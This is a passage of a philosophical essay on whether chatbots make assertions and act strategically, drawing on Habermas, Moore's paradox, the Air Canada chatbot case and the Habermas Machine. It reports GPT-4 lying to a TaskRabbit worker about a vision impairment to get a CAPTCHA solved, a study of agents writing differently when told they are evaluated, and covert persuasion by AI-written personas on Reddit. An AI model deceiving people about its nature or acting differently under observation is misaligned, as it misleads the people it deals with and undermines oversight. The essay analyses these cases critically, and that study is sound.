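Williams and Bayne reject both compromises and propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions". They compare chatbots to young children, who say things that are true or false before they can take on everything that an adult assertion involves. This makes chatbots a borderline case of assertion, so we don't have to say that they either assert or don't. The proposal doesn't help much with the refund, though, because Air Canada would still have had to explain why it let a chatbot that could only make proto-assertions answer its customers.

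### The airport loudspeaker

All these critics require something more than the words themselves, and Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller asked in 2020 why that should matter. When an airport employee announces over a loudspeaker that a flight is leaving from gate 12, she makes an assertion. If a computer makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker, it sounds the same to the passengers, and they learn the same thing for the same reasons. Why isn't that an assertion too?

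Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, turns this into a general reply to the critics. A defender of chatbots can concede that assertion, by definition, requires beliefs and intentions, and say that chatbots make "quasi-assertions" instead. If quasi-assertions pass on knowledge as assertions do, the critics are right only about which word to use.

Almotahari then rejects this reply. People typically pass on knowledge by cooperating in Grice's sense, where the speaker takes the hearer's purpose into account and tries to get things right for her. Almotahari calls this discursive respect and argues that in a joint undertaking, whoever receives it owes it in return. You owe someone an explanation if you walk away while they are answering your question, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab in the middle of its answer. Almotahari infers that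 the chatbot never had this respect for you, so it wasn't cooperating and can't have made an assertion.

The observation about the tab is correct, but the inference from it is doubtful. Passengers who put in their earphones during a gate announcement don't owe the employee an apology, even though she may be doing her best to tell them the right gate. Almotahari suggests that we owe discursive respect only to those whom disrespect can harm. If so, the fact that we don't owe a chatbot this respect could show only that disrespect can't harm it. That would leave open whether the chatbot is disposed to get things right for its user.

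A better reason to resist the example is that the employee probably reads out whatever the operations desk sends her, and passengers will blame the airport or the airline if the gate is wrong. In Goffman's terms, she is only the animator. So the two announcements may be on a par, as Freiman and Miller say, because the company makes the assertion in both cases.

### Choosing a theory of meaning

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton attributes much of this dispute to theories of meaning that people held before chatbots existed. If meaning requires the speaker's intentions that Grice described, a chatbot means nothing by its output. If it requires causal contact with the world, the answer depends on whether that contact can pass through text, as it does when a child learns about electrons from a book. If it requires a biological function, the answer depends on whether a function that designers gave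 a machine can substitute for one. If meaning comes from how people use sentences, challenge them and draw conclusions from them, a chatbot's sentences have meaning.

For some purposes, then, nobody needs to decide which theory is right. Moffatt and the airline could dispute the refund because they agreed about what the sentence meant. Leighton therefore starts from what most theories accept. Chatbots respond to questions, clear up misunderstandings and change their answers when users correct them. Leighton calls this norm-sensitivity and distinguishes it from norm-responsibility, which requires a speaker to recognise a statement as its own and accept an obligation to defend or withdraw it. On this view, current models have only norm-sensitivity. For example, a model may apologise for giving the wrong capital of Australia and then give the same wrong answer in the next conversation.

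Leighton argues that adding memory would not be enough to fix this, because a system can retrieve an old statement without being bound by it. The system would also have to treat a conflict between the old statement and what it says now as its own problem, and either explain the difference or take one of them back.

Leighton presents the gap between the two as a difference in kind that better training will not remove, but also says that the analysis applies only to current architectures. These claims are compatible if the distinction is conceptual and which side a given system falls on is an empirical question. But then the claim that present systems entirely lack norm-responsibility needs evidence, and much of Leighton's evidence is that they generate text by statistical prediction. As with Keshet, this doesn't settle the matter by itself.

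Air Canada's chatbot produced the sentence. The airline's representative admitted that it was misleading and said the airline would correct it. Leighton would say that the sentence could serve as a commitment, and that the commitment belonged to people and institutions.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that a sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. Someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that belief. Reading the sentence aloud from a worksheet isn't absurd, because the reader isn't asserting it. Moore's paradox therefore offers a way to test whether a language model grasps what assertion requires of a speaker.

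Zheng, Cao and colleagues published the first such test in *Assertion and Belief* in October 2026. They gave twelve models, eleven of them open, sentences in which a speaker named Robin says, for example, that the side gate is closed, and then adds "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" or "but it isn't". They used 200 such statements, asked whether what Robin said made sense, and ran every model with reasoning on and off. With one exception (Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning on), the models ranked the sentences as people do, placing Moore's kind ("but I don't believe that") between the coherent sentence and the contradiction.

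The models might have memorised that sentences of this form are bad, so the researchers reworded them and inserted other material between the two halves. These changes did not make the sentences more acceptable overall in any of the four model families. The researchers also kept the words but changed the situation, so that Robin read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet in class and added her own comment, "but I don't believe that." With reasoning on, the models accepted this 53 percentage points more often than when she was asserting the sentence. The same classroom setting raised acceptance of the coherent sentence by only 6 points. The models evidently responded to the difference between asserting and reading aloud.

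The next, harder test used 50 of the statements. The researchers described twelve situations Robin might be in and asked the models how likely she was to say each of four things, including Moore's kind of sentence. Separately, they told the models what she had said and asked how likely each situation was. If someone interprets a sentence by thinking about what would lead a speaker to say it, their two sets of answers should match.

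The models often gave inconsistent answers about the same situation. In one, Robin has evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most of the models expected her to say that it isn't safe, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe it is." But when given that sentence, many of them treated the same situation as a likely explanation for it. Reasoning made these inconsistencies more common. Without reasoning, the models accepted as explanations between 2% and 34% of the situations in which they had ruled out the sentence, depending on the model family. With reasoning, they accepted between 27% and 58%.

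The written reasoning suggests why, since the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of these texts and often applied a rule about his paradox. The researchers conclude that the models had learned the rule "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers."

The paper lists several limits. The sentences were all in English and followed templates, larger commercial models may do better, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. People might also give inconsistent answers to two long sets of ratings. The study is fairly good evidence about how these models interpret someone else's assertion, but weaker evidence about whether they make assertions themselves, since people can break rules they can recite and follow rules they have never put into words.

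Companies come close to Moore's sentence when they print a notice under a chatbot's answers saying that the answers may be wrong. "You can claim the fare within 90 days, but we don't vouch for this" is not quite absurd, since it can work as a warning. But the notice makes it harder to say that the company has asserted anything, which may be why companies add it.

### Who has to answer

A language model is answerable to some extent, since it will produce reasons when a user asks for them, but it is hard to hold it to what it said. Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can assert something only if its output has the function of describing and those it deals with can sanction it. They think a model with only its first stage of training fails the first condition, because nothing has yet given its output that function. Later training may change this, but Moffatt still had no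 way to penalise the chatbot. Users can mark an answer as bad, and developers may train on their ratings, but it's hard to see this as a penalty unless something is at stake for the model.

Air Canada was fully answerable. Moffatt could write to it for months, and it could have given good reasons, although the ones it gave the tribunal were rather poor. For example, it relied on the terms of its tariff without filing the relevant part. Rivers could order the airline to pay, and the airline could correct the chatbot.

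This is why he didn't have to decide whether the chatbot had spoken. If it was part of the website, its words were the airline's. If it was more like an employee, the airline would probably still have been liable, because employers are generally liable for what their staff carelessly tell customers in the course of their work. Air Canada could have avoided liability only if the chatbot had been independent of it, and Moffatt's claim would then have been against the chatbot, which had no money and no legal existence.

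Monti, Keshet and Leighton also place responsibility on people and institutions. *AI Enters Public Discourse* (Monti, 2024), an earlier paper, holds that those who develop, use and spread machine-written text share a duty to disclose where it came from and to check its validity claims. A shared duty is harder to enforce than Air Canada's was. Nobody had to divide the blame in that case, because the airline sold the ticket, set the refund policy and ran the chatbot.

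Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that someone else can always answer for a chatbot. A speaker who tells you something owes you in particular an answer for it, and Löhr argues that treating the chatbot as a proxy does not identify anyone who owes you that answer. Responsibility then seems to fall on the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility. The proxy view works well in Moffatt's case, because Air Canada had set up the chatbot to answer its customers' questions about its fares.

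If Moffatt had asked a general-purpose chatbot run by another company and got the same sentence, it would have been just as false. But Air Canada would probably not have owed him anything for it. The other company would have had little reason to compensate him either, since it had sold him no ticket, had no refund policy to honour and had probably warned its users to check its answers.

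## Persuasion on a debate forum: whether a machine can act strategically

Unlike Air Canada's customers, the members of r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, did not know they were dealing with a machine. People post an opinion there for others to argue against, and they award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. Over several months, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models write comments for the forum and posted them from accounts that looked like those of ordinary members. They posted more than 1,700 of these comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The personas included a survivor of sexual assault, a counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025.

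If a person had written the comments, Habermas would probably have called them concealed strategic action, in which one party pursues its own goal while the others believe that everyone is trying to reach an understanding. It is less clear whether this description can apply to a machine.

### Aims that a speaker can declare

The idea builds on Austin's distinction between illocutionary acts, such as asserting, and their perlocutionary effects. In *On the Pragmatics of Communication*, Habermas (1998) gives the example of a woman who deliberately frightens a friend by telling him she has given notice at her firm. Nothing in her sentence shows that she meant to frighten him, and in other circumstances the same news might have relieved him.

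In 1981 Habermas held that a speaker always has to hide such an aim, but in a 1996 essay he qualified this by distinguishing three kinds of effect. Some follow from the content of what the speaker says, as when someone carries out an order. Others depend on the circumstances, like the friend's fright. Only the third kind depends on the hearer not noticing the speaker's aim. Threats are not of this kind, because a threat works only if the victim recognises it.

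Concealed strategic action takes two forms. In manipulation, the speaker knows she is only pretending to seek an understanding. In what Habermas calls systematically distorted communication, she has also deceived herself and believes she is seeking one.

Persuasion is a standard example of an effect produced by speaking, but nobody on r/changemyview has to hide the wish to persuade, because the posters ask for it. Habermas also counts it as ordinary success in communicative action when a reader accepts an argument because its reasons seem good. So trying to change people's views was not underhand, but the Zurich accounts hid who was speaking and what the comments were for. Opening a comment with "I am a black man" invites readers to give weight to the writer's experience, and here there was no such experience.

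### Whose strategy was it?

In a statement to the moderators, which appears in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers said that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study "unfeasible". This is very close to Habermas's test, since their plan could work only if the members didn't know about it. They also said that they had written none of the comments but had reviewed each one by hand to make sure it wasn't harmful. Someone who reads and sends a letter drafted by an assistant is responsible for sending it, so the strategy was at least partly the researchers' own. The moderators evidently thought so, since they accused the researchers, not the models, of manipulating people.

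The strategy is slightly odd, though, because the researchers wanted to find out whether the comments would change people's minds, so a comment that failed was also useful to them. They may not have cared whether any particular poster was persuaded. The models' task was to persuade that poster, and the researchers left much of the choice of how to do it to software. According to Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit*, a separate bot scanned users' profiles to make the comments more effective. In a confidence trick, an accomplice who picks the lie to suit the victim is usually a strategist too, even if somebody else planned the trick. Whether software that picks the lie is also a strategist depends on whether software can be strategic at all.

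The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first declined to block publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the university later said the results would not be published. So there is no peer-reviewed figure for how persuasive the comments were.

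Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Her worry fits Habermas's claim that strategic uses of language are parasitic on uses aimed at mutual understanding. The fake accounts could persuade people only because most of the forum's members were what they claimed to be. Each time members discover such accounts, they have a reason to stop assuming that others are what they claim to be.

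### Neither communicative nor strategic

Strategic action in Habermas's sense requires an actor with an end in view, and a system without intentions has none. A mosquito trap, for example, lures insects with a smell, but the strategy belongs to the person who designed it. So even if a chatbot can't be seeking an understanding, it doesn't follow that its use of words must be strategic, though people sometimes reason this way.

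For game theorists, a strategy is a rule that settles what a player does in each situation, so a poker program has one whether or not it wants anything. An interpretationist would ask for more: that we can predict what the system writes by assuming that it picks its words for their effect on someone. Habermas asks for still more, because he starts from what speakers themselves know. He thinks competent speakers can tell, at least intuitively, whether they are trying to influence someone or to reach an understanding with them. A machine might meet the first two standards without having any such knowledge.

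### Nine kinds of "intent"

Before the news from Zurich broke, Dönmez and Falenska (2025), two researchers at the University of Stuttgart, had been studying the same forum without deceiving anyone. For *I understand your perspective*, they took 13,504 social and political posts from before 2016, when no language model could have written the replies. They added "You have one chance to change my view. Answer:" to each post and had three models, all now old, write one reply each. They compared these replies with 7,254 human comments that had won a delta.

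They used automatic classifiers to look for nine "social dimensions" in each text, which they treat as illocutionary intents:

- knowledge, power and status
- trust, support and similarity
- identity, fun and conflict

"I understand your perspective" counts as a sign of trust. "I'm glad to know we agree on this" counts as similarity.

Human comments that won a delta had 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge than those that didn't, and 58% higher odds of conveying similarity. Compared with these successful comments, the models' replies had 47% lower odds of conveying knowledge and 39% lower odds of conveying similarity, but more than six times the odds of offering support. Nearly all of the models' replies also expressed trust, which was the second rarest dimension in the successful human comments.

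Dönmez and Falenska showed crowdworkers 100 posts, each with a successful human comment and one by GPT-3.5. In 83% of cases, most of the three judges thought the model's comment was more likely to change the poster's view. They also agreed with the model's comments more often (92 against 66). The show of trust doesn't obviously explain the preference, because it was about the same whether the human comment relied on trust or on knowledge.

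The crowdworkers were guessing what would persuade someone else. The human comments had changed the poster's view, or at least won a delta, but no poster ever read the models' replies. The 83% figure therefore measures what strangers expect to be persuasive, which may differ from what persuades a person who holds the opinion.

The word "intent" is also a problem. Fun and similarity, unlike warning and promising, are not illocutionary acts. Dönmez and Falenska explain illocutionary force partly as the capacity to influence a listener's perspective, which is closer to what Austin meant by a perlocutionary effect. The classifiers also score only the text, so they would give "I understand your perspective" the same score whether it came from a friend, a fraudster, or a program that prints it above every reply.

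Dönmez and Falenska suggest that the models learned to write this way from training on human preferences. If so, the effect on readers does help explain the replies, because raters liked earlier outputs of this sort. But pleasing a rater is different from changing a poster's mind, so the training may have given "I understand your perspective" a function without giving the model the goal of persuading anyone.

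### Telling a model that it is being watched

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, claim to have found a sort of strategic action in the models themselves. They set four agents running on GPT-5.2 to debate whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. They ran 100 debates of up to ten rounds, and changed only a notice in the instructions about who was watching. Depending on the version, the notice said that

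1. university researchers were observing and evaluating the agents,
2. someone was doing so, without mention of a university,
3. an automated auditing system was doing so, with no humans present,
4. university researchers were the audience but were not observing or evaluating anything, or
5. nobody was observing.

The main measure was how much variety of vocabulary, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, rose between the first round and the last. It rose most, by 24.9%, when researchers were evaluating the debate, and least, by 17.7%, when they were only an audience. This was the only significant difference between versions after correction for multiple comparisons. The rise was 20.6% with nobody watching, and its difference from the rise under evaluation could easily be chance. The agents also wrote about 3% more per message for the passive audience. So the notice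 made some difference to the writing, but the study is weak evidence for what its title claims.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo call the pattern "functional strategic action", meaning behaviour with the structure of strategic action but without the mental states that Habermas's theory requires. They say repeatedly that they attribute no intentions or awareness to the models. The term would be reasonable if they had said what strategic action does and then shown that something in the models does it, as in Lewis's way of defining mental states. But the function of strategic action is to get something out of another party, and there was nothing in the experiment for the agents to get. A more varied vocabulary did not earn them better evaluations, as far as the study shows, and the researchers did not test whether the agents used it to try to get them.

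The study measured sensitivity to context, which isn't unique to strategic action. Communicative actors also adjust to their audience. A doctor, for example, uses different words with a child than with a colleague, usually to be understood. A model might also write more formally after a notice about evaluation simply because formal writing tends to follow such notices in its training text. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism. Their use of "functional" begs the question, because it assumes that the adjustment has a purpose and that this purpose is success rather than understanding.

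A better test would change what the evaluator rewards, check whether the agents' writing changed to match, and give the agents something to gain by hiding their aim. In the current experiment, the researchers are the clearest candidates for concealed strategic action, because they used the notice in 40 of the debates to claim that nobody was recording.

### The lie to the TaskRabbit worker

A better-known case does have a goal and a concealed aim. In March 2023, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described a test of an early version of the model by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had the model reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot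 and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

News stories often left out how much help the model had. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell read the testers' own account and pointed out that a person had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. But nobody seems to have told the model to lie.

On one reading, the model formed an intention to deceive during the conversation. The worker's question threatened its plan, so it chose a false answer that removed the threat. This matches Habermas's description of manipulation almost exactly, since the answer could work only if the worker took it to be sincere. The model wrote out the plan in its reasoning before it answered, but such text may not reflect what produced the answer. There is also no evidence here from inside the model, like the evidence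 for planned rhymes.

On the other reading, the prompt gave the model a role, something like a resourceful program trying to get things done on the internet. Such programs often lie in stories, and the model continued the text as one of those stories would go.

### Modelling an author

These readings may be closer than they look. Andreas (2022) points out in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model's training texts come from many people who contradict one another, but each text usually has an author with fairly consistent beliefs and aims. Inferring what sort of author wrote the beginning of a text therefore helps a model predict how it continues.

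Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote which. A probe could identify the type of author from the network's activations halfway through an article with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

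The network as a whole has no beliefs about the encyclopedia's world, since its articles contradict one another. Andreas says it is clearly not an agent with communicative intent. But within a single article, it keeps track of an author's beliefs, and what it writes depends on them. He thinks larger models sometimes do the same with desires and intentions. In one experiment he cites, a prompt that presented the answers as the work of a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%.

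In the TaskRabbit case, this suggests that the model inferred an author who wants to pass for human, and that its representation of this aim guided the lie. Andreas claims that such a representation relates to the text in the same way that a real speaker's intention relates to her words. The obvious reply is that a system can represent an intention without having it. A crime novelist, for example, can work out a murderer's plan in detail and let it guide her writing without intending to kill anybody.

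### Only playing a part

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, and his colleagues Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed the comparison with fiction in "Role play with large language models" (2023). They suggest describing a chatbot as playing a character who wants or believes something, so that we can use everyday psychological words without applying them to the network itself.

Shanahan and his colleagues use the game of twenty questions as an example. A person who says "I've thought of something" has picked an object, but a chatbot may not have. If a user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits its earlier replies equally well. They therefore describe the model as maintaining many possible characters and narrowing them down as the conversation goes on. The vision impairment may not have been fixed in advance either. In another run, the character might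 have had a broken screen instead, though it might still have hidden that it was a program.

Shanahan and his colleagues recognise that the comparison with actors is limited, because in their view the network has no private agenda. An actor who plays Iago has his own plans for after the show, and when we say he is only playing a villain, we mean that he really wants something else. If the network has no such agenda, the character's aims are the only ones the machine has, and saying that it is "only playing" tells us much less. Later training complicates the comparison further, since it makes a chatbot play much the same helpful character in almost every conversation. People also grow into jobs they began by imitating. A new nurse may start by copying other nurses, but at some point we stop describing this as playing a role.

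A role can also have real effects, because a character who can send messages to strangers may get them to do things. Shanahan and his colleagues acknowledge that it would be little consolation to someone tricked into sending money that the chatbot was only playing a role. This is a good reason not to treat role play as harmless, but it doesn't show that the machine intends anything, since things without intentions, such as floods, also do damage.

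The two readings make different predictions. If the lie was a means to an end, the model should tell the truth when honesty would get the puzzle solved just as easily, and it should change its story if the worker offered help only to programs. If the prompt merely led it to play a schemer, it should keep lying even when it has nothing to gain. A single conversation, in which a person operated the website, isn't enough to tell which reading is right.

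## The Habermas Machine: agreement drafted by a model

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in October 2024, writes text to help people agree. Its users know that an algorithm writes what they read, whereas the comments on r/changemyview could work only if readers did not know where they came from. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named the machine after Habermas in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* because he thought that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. They had not asked his permission, and he was horrified when he heard about it, according to a *New Yorker* article by Alex Ross that Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Advantages of the Principled Public Sphere Part 2*.

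The participants may end up agreeing on a sentence that none of them wrote, generated by a system that may not understand it.

### One question, step by step

One of the study's questions was whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16. Suppose Anna, Ben and three others answer it. Each has five minutes to write a paragraph in private. Anna writes that people who pay tax at 16 should have a say in how the government spends it. Ben writes that most 16-year-olds would vote the way their parents do. The procedure then runs as follows.

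1. A language model takes all five paragraphs as input and drafts 16 statements that might speak for the whole group.
2. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, given what that person wrote.
3. A voting rule combines the five predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats these steps to get several winning drafts.
4. The five people rank those drafts themselves, and the same rule selects one.
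5. Each person privately writes a criticism of it. Ben might say that hardly anyone of 16 earns enough to pay income tax.
6. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements. The group ranks these too, and each person then chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

The researchers trained the second model on rankings by earlier participants. It gives each draft a score *r* for each person, and the probability that the person prefers draft A to draft B is

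1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If draft A scores one point higher than draft B for Anna, the model predicts about a 73% chance that she prefers A. The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts two at a time, and a draft that beats all the others wins. Near-identical drafts can't split the vote and let a less popular one win.

### What happened in the experiments

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one experiment, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. They gave the mediators instructions and promised them a bonus for every statement their group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs in an experiment that left out the round of criticism. The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words against 105, but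 participants still agreed with them more when the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though not significantly better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

In other experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. They might simply have favoured whatever came last, so the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and then rank some statements. These people ranked the statements that took the criticisms into account above those that did not.

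The researchers measured division as the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a proposal and the share that disagreed. A three-to-two split scores 20 points, and a four-to-one split scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, roughly as if one person had joined the majority in every fifth group. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

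A further 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their groups remained as divided as before. They couldn't reply to one another and wrote no criticisms, so the phrase "directly exchanged views" in the paper's summary overstates their contact. The experiment therefore compares the machine with reading other people's opinions, not with having a conversation.

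The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people recruited to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. It met for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023. Participants endorsed the group statements about as strongly as earlier participants had, and the groups again became less divided. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five there was some evidence that opinion moved in a consistent direction. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't move. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one didn't hear from experts.

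Later work has mostly been about scale. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) asks whether a system like this could include very large numbers of people without giving up serious discussion or an equal say. It suggests seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find a statement for each table, then combine the tables ten at a time, and finally combine the ten results. People would still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes delegating that work to AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf.

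### Approval and reasons

As Monti explains, Habermas thought that everyone's approval justifies a norm only if they take part in a practical discourse, and he insisted "that a real discourse be carried out". People have to give one another their reasons, rather than each considering alone whether she could assent, because only then can they know that they have become convinced together.

Anna and Ben each more or less consider alone whether to assent. Ben rejects Anna's claim to truth with his point about income tax, which goes to the system and may change the next draft. But Anna never learns that someone disputed her claim, so she can't argue back that 16-year-olds pay VAT on most of what they buy.

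The system selects a draft through a simulated election, in which the second model predicts whether people will approve of a statement, not whether they will have good reasons. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, this election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups strongly endorsed. A draft could win because everyone finds its reasons convincing or because it is too vague to annoy anyone. Outside raters found the statements informative, which is evidence against vagueness in groups of five, but the essay concedes that aiming for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements.

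In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas distinguished a consensus, which everyone accepts for the same reasons, from a compromise, which each party may accept for different reasons. Predicted approval doesn't distinguish between the two. Tessler and colleagues claim only to have found "common ground", which people can accept as a basis for further discussion. They acknowledge that some participants may endorse a statement they partly disagree with because they think the process was fair. Common ground is a sensible aim, but it is less than the consensus that the machine's name suggests.

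Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator can produce. Part of the objection, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), is that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition of discourse, never as the goal that deliberation should be organised around. People who argue seriously have to assume that they could agree, but it doesn't follow that somebody should steer them to agreement.

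### Secretary or substitute

The machine's defenders can say that it only writes drafts and that the participants decide whether to agree. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes the machine's outputs as proposals that people can criticise, refine and reject. A committee that adopts its secretary's draft has made its own decision, even if the secretary paid little attention while writing it.

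The experiments give this view some support. People's written criticisms led to statements they liked better. The researchers placed each statement on a scale from agreement to disagreement with the proposal, and 96% fell within the range of the group's own opinions, so the system rarely introduced a more extreme position. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, but their views had a weight of about 36% in the revised statements. Opinion still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Writing in private may also help people say what they really think.

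Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the design leaves people with only two jobs, writing opinions and rating them, and that they do both alone. A language model even wrote the questions, though the researchers supplied examples and vetted the results. According to a conference abstract from the Australian Political Studies Association, such systems resemble sophisticated surveys more than genuine deliberation. That comparison is a little unfair, because survey respondents don't critique a text based on each other's answers.

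Private participation also makes sincerity harder to check. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* acknowledges that the system assumes people give their real opinions. Anyone who exaggerates to move the draft closer to her own view is acting strategically, and the others can't question her or watch how she behaves afterwards.

Whether the machine is an instrument of discussion or a replacement for it seems to depend on what people do with the statement. If Anna, Ben and the others met and argued about the statement, the machine would be an instrument of their communicative action. If a council adopted the statement because it ranked well, the procedure would have replaced the argument. Delegating the discussion to AI representatives would go further, because the people they represent might exchange no reasons at all.

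### Whose words for what people want

Monti denies that chatbots are communicative agents but worries about their effect on people, who are. Habermas held that people interpret their wants in words they learned from others. If so, they also need others to question those interpretations. An employee who says she wants respect may realise, when a colleague presses her, that she mainly wants her boss to stop changing her shifts without asking.

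A chatbot can also prompt this sort of rethinking, but in Monti's view it has no wants of its own to reconsider, so only the user's understanding can change. The values in its suggestions come from its training texts and its developers' choices, which an ordinary user can't discuss with it on equal terms. He thinks that if such systems became part of everyday public discussion, they could narrow the language people use to work out what matters to them.

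He calls this a risk of domination, the philosopher Philip Pettit's term for the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices that another person is in a position to make. A company or government that controlled a popular chatbot could, for instance, filter out certain political opinions without answering to the people who use it.

Monti writes about chatbots in general and does not discuss the Habermas Machine, but one of the machine's results is relevant. In two-thirds of the rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. In 60% of rounds, they said that their view had not changed. So in at least a quarter of the rounds, people must have preferred the machine's wording even though they reported no change in their view. This may be harmless, since they had only five minutes to write their own opinions.

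Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards a proposal when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. But they measured only how far a statement leaned for or against the proposal, so their test could miss an influence on vocabulary. Even a test that found no influence at all wouldn't remove the worry about domination, because Pettit defines domination by what someone is able to do, and whoever runs the system could change the voting rule to favour one part of the group.

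Human mediators stand outside the agreement too. Like the machine, a divorce mediator suggests wording for what each side wants, but she won't live in the house or share custody. The Habermas Machine's procedure copies a form of mediation in which the mediator meets each party separately. In the rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, the groups' views converged in a similar way, though this finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

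The reply shows that a drafter need not be a party to the agreement. It doesn't fully answer Monti, because a human mediator is answerable to the couple. They can ask her why she wrote "the family home" instead of "Peter's house", and complain if she favours one of them. She also works with one couple at a time, while a single model could supply the wording for thousands of groups. Monti's worry about domination is therefore stronger for a system that everyone uses than for five people reading a draft.

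### Does the drafter have to understand?

Suppose two sisters are arguing about their mother's furniture when a parrot squawks "Split it evenly!" If they accepted the suggestion, their agreement would be as good as if a lawyer had proposed it. The parrot supplies the words, and the sisters make them an agreement by adopting them and being ready to answer for them. It seems that people can share the meaning of a text even if whoever or whatever drafted it doesn't.

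It does require the sisters to mean the same thing by "evenly". One may be thinking of the number of pieces and the other of their value, but they will probably find this out when they start dividing things up. The Habermas Machine gives people less opportunity to discover such a misunderstanding. Anna and Ben might rank the statements identically and both endorse one saying that young people deserve more of a say, even though she means votes and he means school councils. A criticism might reveal the difference, but only if one of them already suspected it.

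A drafter that understood the statement might notice the ambiguity and ask about it. Anna and Ben could also clear it up by explaining to each other what the group had just agreed to.

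## A naming game among language models: meaning shared without people

Anna and Ben could clear up their misunderstanding because both had learned English from other people. Researchers have gotten language models to converge on a word without any person taking part. If the models end up sharing a meaning, the shared meaning part of the definition of agency can be met without people.

People can't have founded language by agreement, since they would have needed a language to agree in. David Lewis, whose way of defining mental states came up with the rhyming model, offered an answer in *Convention* (1969). British drivers keep left because each expects the others to, and they would keep right if everyone else did. This could have started by accident, without a meeting or a law. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes summarise Lewis's full definition. A regularity in behaviour is a convention in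 a population if

1. everyone follows it,
2. everyone believes that the others follow it,
3. this belief gives everyone a good reason to follow it too,
4. everyone prefers this to the obvious alternatives,
5. some other regularity could have met these conditions, and
6. all this is common knowledge.

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2005), every student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late. That alone doesn't make it common knowledge, because each student may think she is the only one who knows.

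### Two players and two letters

Suppose two players each pick the letter Q or M without seeing the other's choice. Both gain if their letters match and lose if they don't.

| | Partner picks Q | Partner picks M |
|---|---|---|
| **You pick Q** | +100 each | −50 each |
| **You pick M** | −50 each | +100 each |

If you think your partner will pick M with probability *p*, then M is worth 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50 to you, and Q is worth 100 − 150*p*. M is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. At one half, both letters are worth 25, so the payoffs don't favor either one. Your partner has the same problem, and his best choice depends on yours. But if you both happen to pick M once, each of you has some reason to expect M from the other next time.

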